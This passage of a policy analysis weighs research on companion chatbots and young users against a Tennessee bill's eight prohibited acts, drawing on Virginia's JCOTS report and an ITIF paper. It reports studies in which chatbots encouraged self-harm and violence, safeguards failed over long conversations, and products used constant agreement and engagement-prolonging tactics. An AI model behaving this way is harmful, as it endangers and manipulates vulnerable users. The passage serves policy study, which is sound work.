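Users' accounts are better at showing what the harm looks like. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers and companion chatbots. The posts described finding comfort, exploring identity and practicing for real relationships, but also dependence and trouble at school. Some users felt guilt or grief over a chatbot although they knew it was artificial. People with dramatic experiences are more likely to post, so the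 posts cannot show how common each effect is.

Some children may be more exposed than others. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of research on young users, cites a survey by the British group Internet Matters in which 35 percent of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50 percent among children with special educational needs or health conditions that required professional help. Feeling that way is not itself an injury, but these children may be harmed the most if the chatbot gives bad advice.

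### How chatbots answer people in crisis

The evidence is stronger on suicide because researchers can judge a chatbot's reply without waiting to see what happens to the user. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, describes a test of how chatbots responded to adolescents' mental health emergencies. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 22.2 percent for companion chatbots. The general-purpose chatbots were also much more likely to recognize that the user needed a clinician.

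Even at the better figure, up to one reply in five was not appropriate. But the gap suggests that the failures are avoidable in language models. Both kinds of product use the same technology, so the difference probably comes from training, instructions and filters, which companies control. JCOTS also cites a 2026 study in which models trained specifically for mental health support handled crises significantly better than general-purpose models did.

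Chatbots can respond worse in real conversations than in tests. In another study that JCOTS describes, researchers read more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long use of a chatbot had done them severe psychological harm. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4 percent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10 percent. When users expressed thoughts of violence toward others, the chatbots encouraged them a third of the time.

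The researchers chose those 19 people because something had gone wrong, so the percentages don't show how common these problems are among ordinary users. The findings do show that chatbots on the market have encouraged suicide and violence. Until then, the evidence for this came largely from allegations in lawsuits and from news reports. Conversation length is one likely reason the findings differ from the test results. Kira Allmann, who wrote the JCOTS report, said in an interview that the risk of harm often increases with longer conversations (Hendrix, 2026, *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*). JCOTS cites evidence that long exchanges can make a chatbot's safeguards fail. A test that sends one alarming message in a new conversation would miss this. Adam Raine had been using ChatGPT for months, according to his parents.

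All of these results are from before August 2026, and companies have since released new models that may do better or worse. TACIR would need new tests with long conversations before relying on any particular percentage.

### Virginia's reading of the evidence

Virginia's legislature was in a similar position to Tennessee's. Two chatbot bills failed there in the 2026 session, and legislators sent them for study to JCOTS, a research agency with two full-time staff. According to Allmann, the bills failed partly because legislators feared that the federal government would withhold broadband money under Trump's executive order.

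JCOTS found little evidence that any design feature causes emotional harm across the population. It still recommended legislation, reasoning that some users had suffered extreme harm, that companies had not shown they would make their products safe voluntarily, and that outsiders cannot do the missing research while companies keep the data to themselves. It pointed to social media, where legislators waited for firmer science and companies' voluntary promises did little in the meantime.

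That argument justifies some kinds of law better than others. If the evidence is incomplete, a requirement to publish safety tests and report incidents does little harm when the fears turn out to be exaggerated, and it produces the evidence that would show this. A 15-year prison sentence is harder to undo. JCOTS accordingly wanted rules against extreme harms to users of any age, rules on design features instead of content, more transparency, and a later review of whether the law had worked, but it did not propose to forbid emotional support.

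In October, Virginia legislators approved priorities for regulating chatbots, focusing on child safety, parental controls and mental health risks (Thompson, 2026, *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots*). This focus was narrower than the one JCOTS had proposed, since much of the documented harm happened to adults.

### The case against bans

The fullest recent argument against prohibition is *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), by the policy analyst Alex Ambrose, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. The paper opposes mandatory time limits, content restrictions, age checks for everyone and bans on chatbots for minors. Ambrose argues that such rules cut children off from the benefits of chatbots without addressing specific dangers. She wants parents to decide,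 using controls for time, privacy and flattering language, because what harms one child may be valuable to another.

She also points to a shortage of care. More than 122 million Americans live in areas without enough mental health professionals, and a chatbot is available at night, when a teenager may have no one else to talk to. This is a serious argument against the emotional support clause in particular. But people's need for help isn't evidence that a general-purpose chatbot provides it, and the best trial results come from purpose-built products used under supervision.

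Ambrose supports laws that require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services. She also supports standards for chatbots that offer professional services, modeled on a Utah law under which licensed therapists take part in developing mental health chatbots and tests must show that the chatbot is no riskier than a human therapist.

She is less convincing when she tells legislators not to "scapegoat sycophancy", because flattery is one of the few features whose effects researchers have tested in a large trial. Parental controls also would not help an adult like Hebert.

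JCOTS and ITIF disagree most sharply about whether companion chatbots need their own category. ITIF wants the law to separate them from general assistants, so that a rule about attachment does not burden a shop's customer service bot. JCOTS considers the distinction meaningless for policy, and cites a British government survey in which only 5 percent of people who used AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. The crisis tests suggest that companion chatbots are more dangerous, but most people who seek emotional support from AI use other products. A rule about what a chatbot does, such as one governing how it answers a suicidal message, avoids the problem because it can apply to both kinds of chatbot.

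### The eight prohibited acts against the evidence

The research bears very unevenly on the eight things that Tennessee General Assembly drafters wanted to stop developers from training AI to do.

| Prohibited act | What the evidence supports | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage suicide | Restricting it, with a tested crisis procedure | Everyone |
| Encourage homicide | Restricting it, though the direct evidence is from very few users | Everyone |
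| Provide emotional support | No ban; supervised treatment chatbots have helped patients | Nobody |
| Form an emotional relationship or act as a companion | Limits on features that build dependence, as a precaution | Minors |
| Pose as a licensed clinician | Banning false claims and testing treatment products, but not banning health information | Everyone |
| Act as a sentient human or invite friendship | Perhaps a limit on claims to be conscious or in love, but not on friendliness | Minors first |
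| Encourage isolation or ask for sensitive data | Restricting pressure to withdraw from others; the trials did not test requests for data | Everyone, especially minors |
| Simulate a human being | No ban; voices did no worse than text at ordinary levels of use | Nobody |

The entries for minors are based more on caution than on proof. Trials on teenagers are scarce, and it would be hard to justify one that assigned a lonely 14-year-old to a possessive chatbot for a year. Legislators who restrict simulated romance for children are making a judgment about an age group that is still learning how relationships work. They may well be right, but no trial has confirmed it.

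They also cannot count on the usual alternative to a ban, a notice that the chatbot is not human. Allmann told Hendrix that many users already know this, and that interrupting an emotional conversation with a notice can distress them. Namvarpour and colleagues found grief even among users who knew their companion was artificial, so although a notice can prevent deception, it probably does little to reduce dependence.

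The two features with the most evidence against them are constant agreement and techniques that prolong a conversation, such as ending every reply with another question or telling a user who wants to leave that the chatbot will miss them. Neither was among the eight acts. The bill as filed would not have applied to a developer who trained a chatbot to agree with everything a user said and to keep the user talking, as long as the chatbot offered no comfort or friendship and did not seem human.
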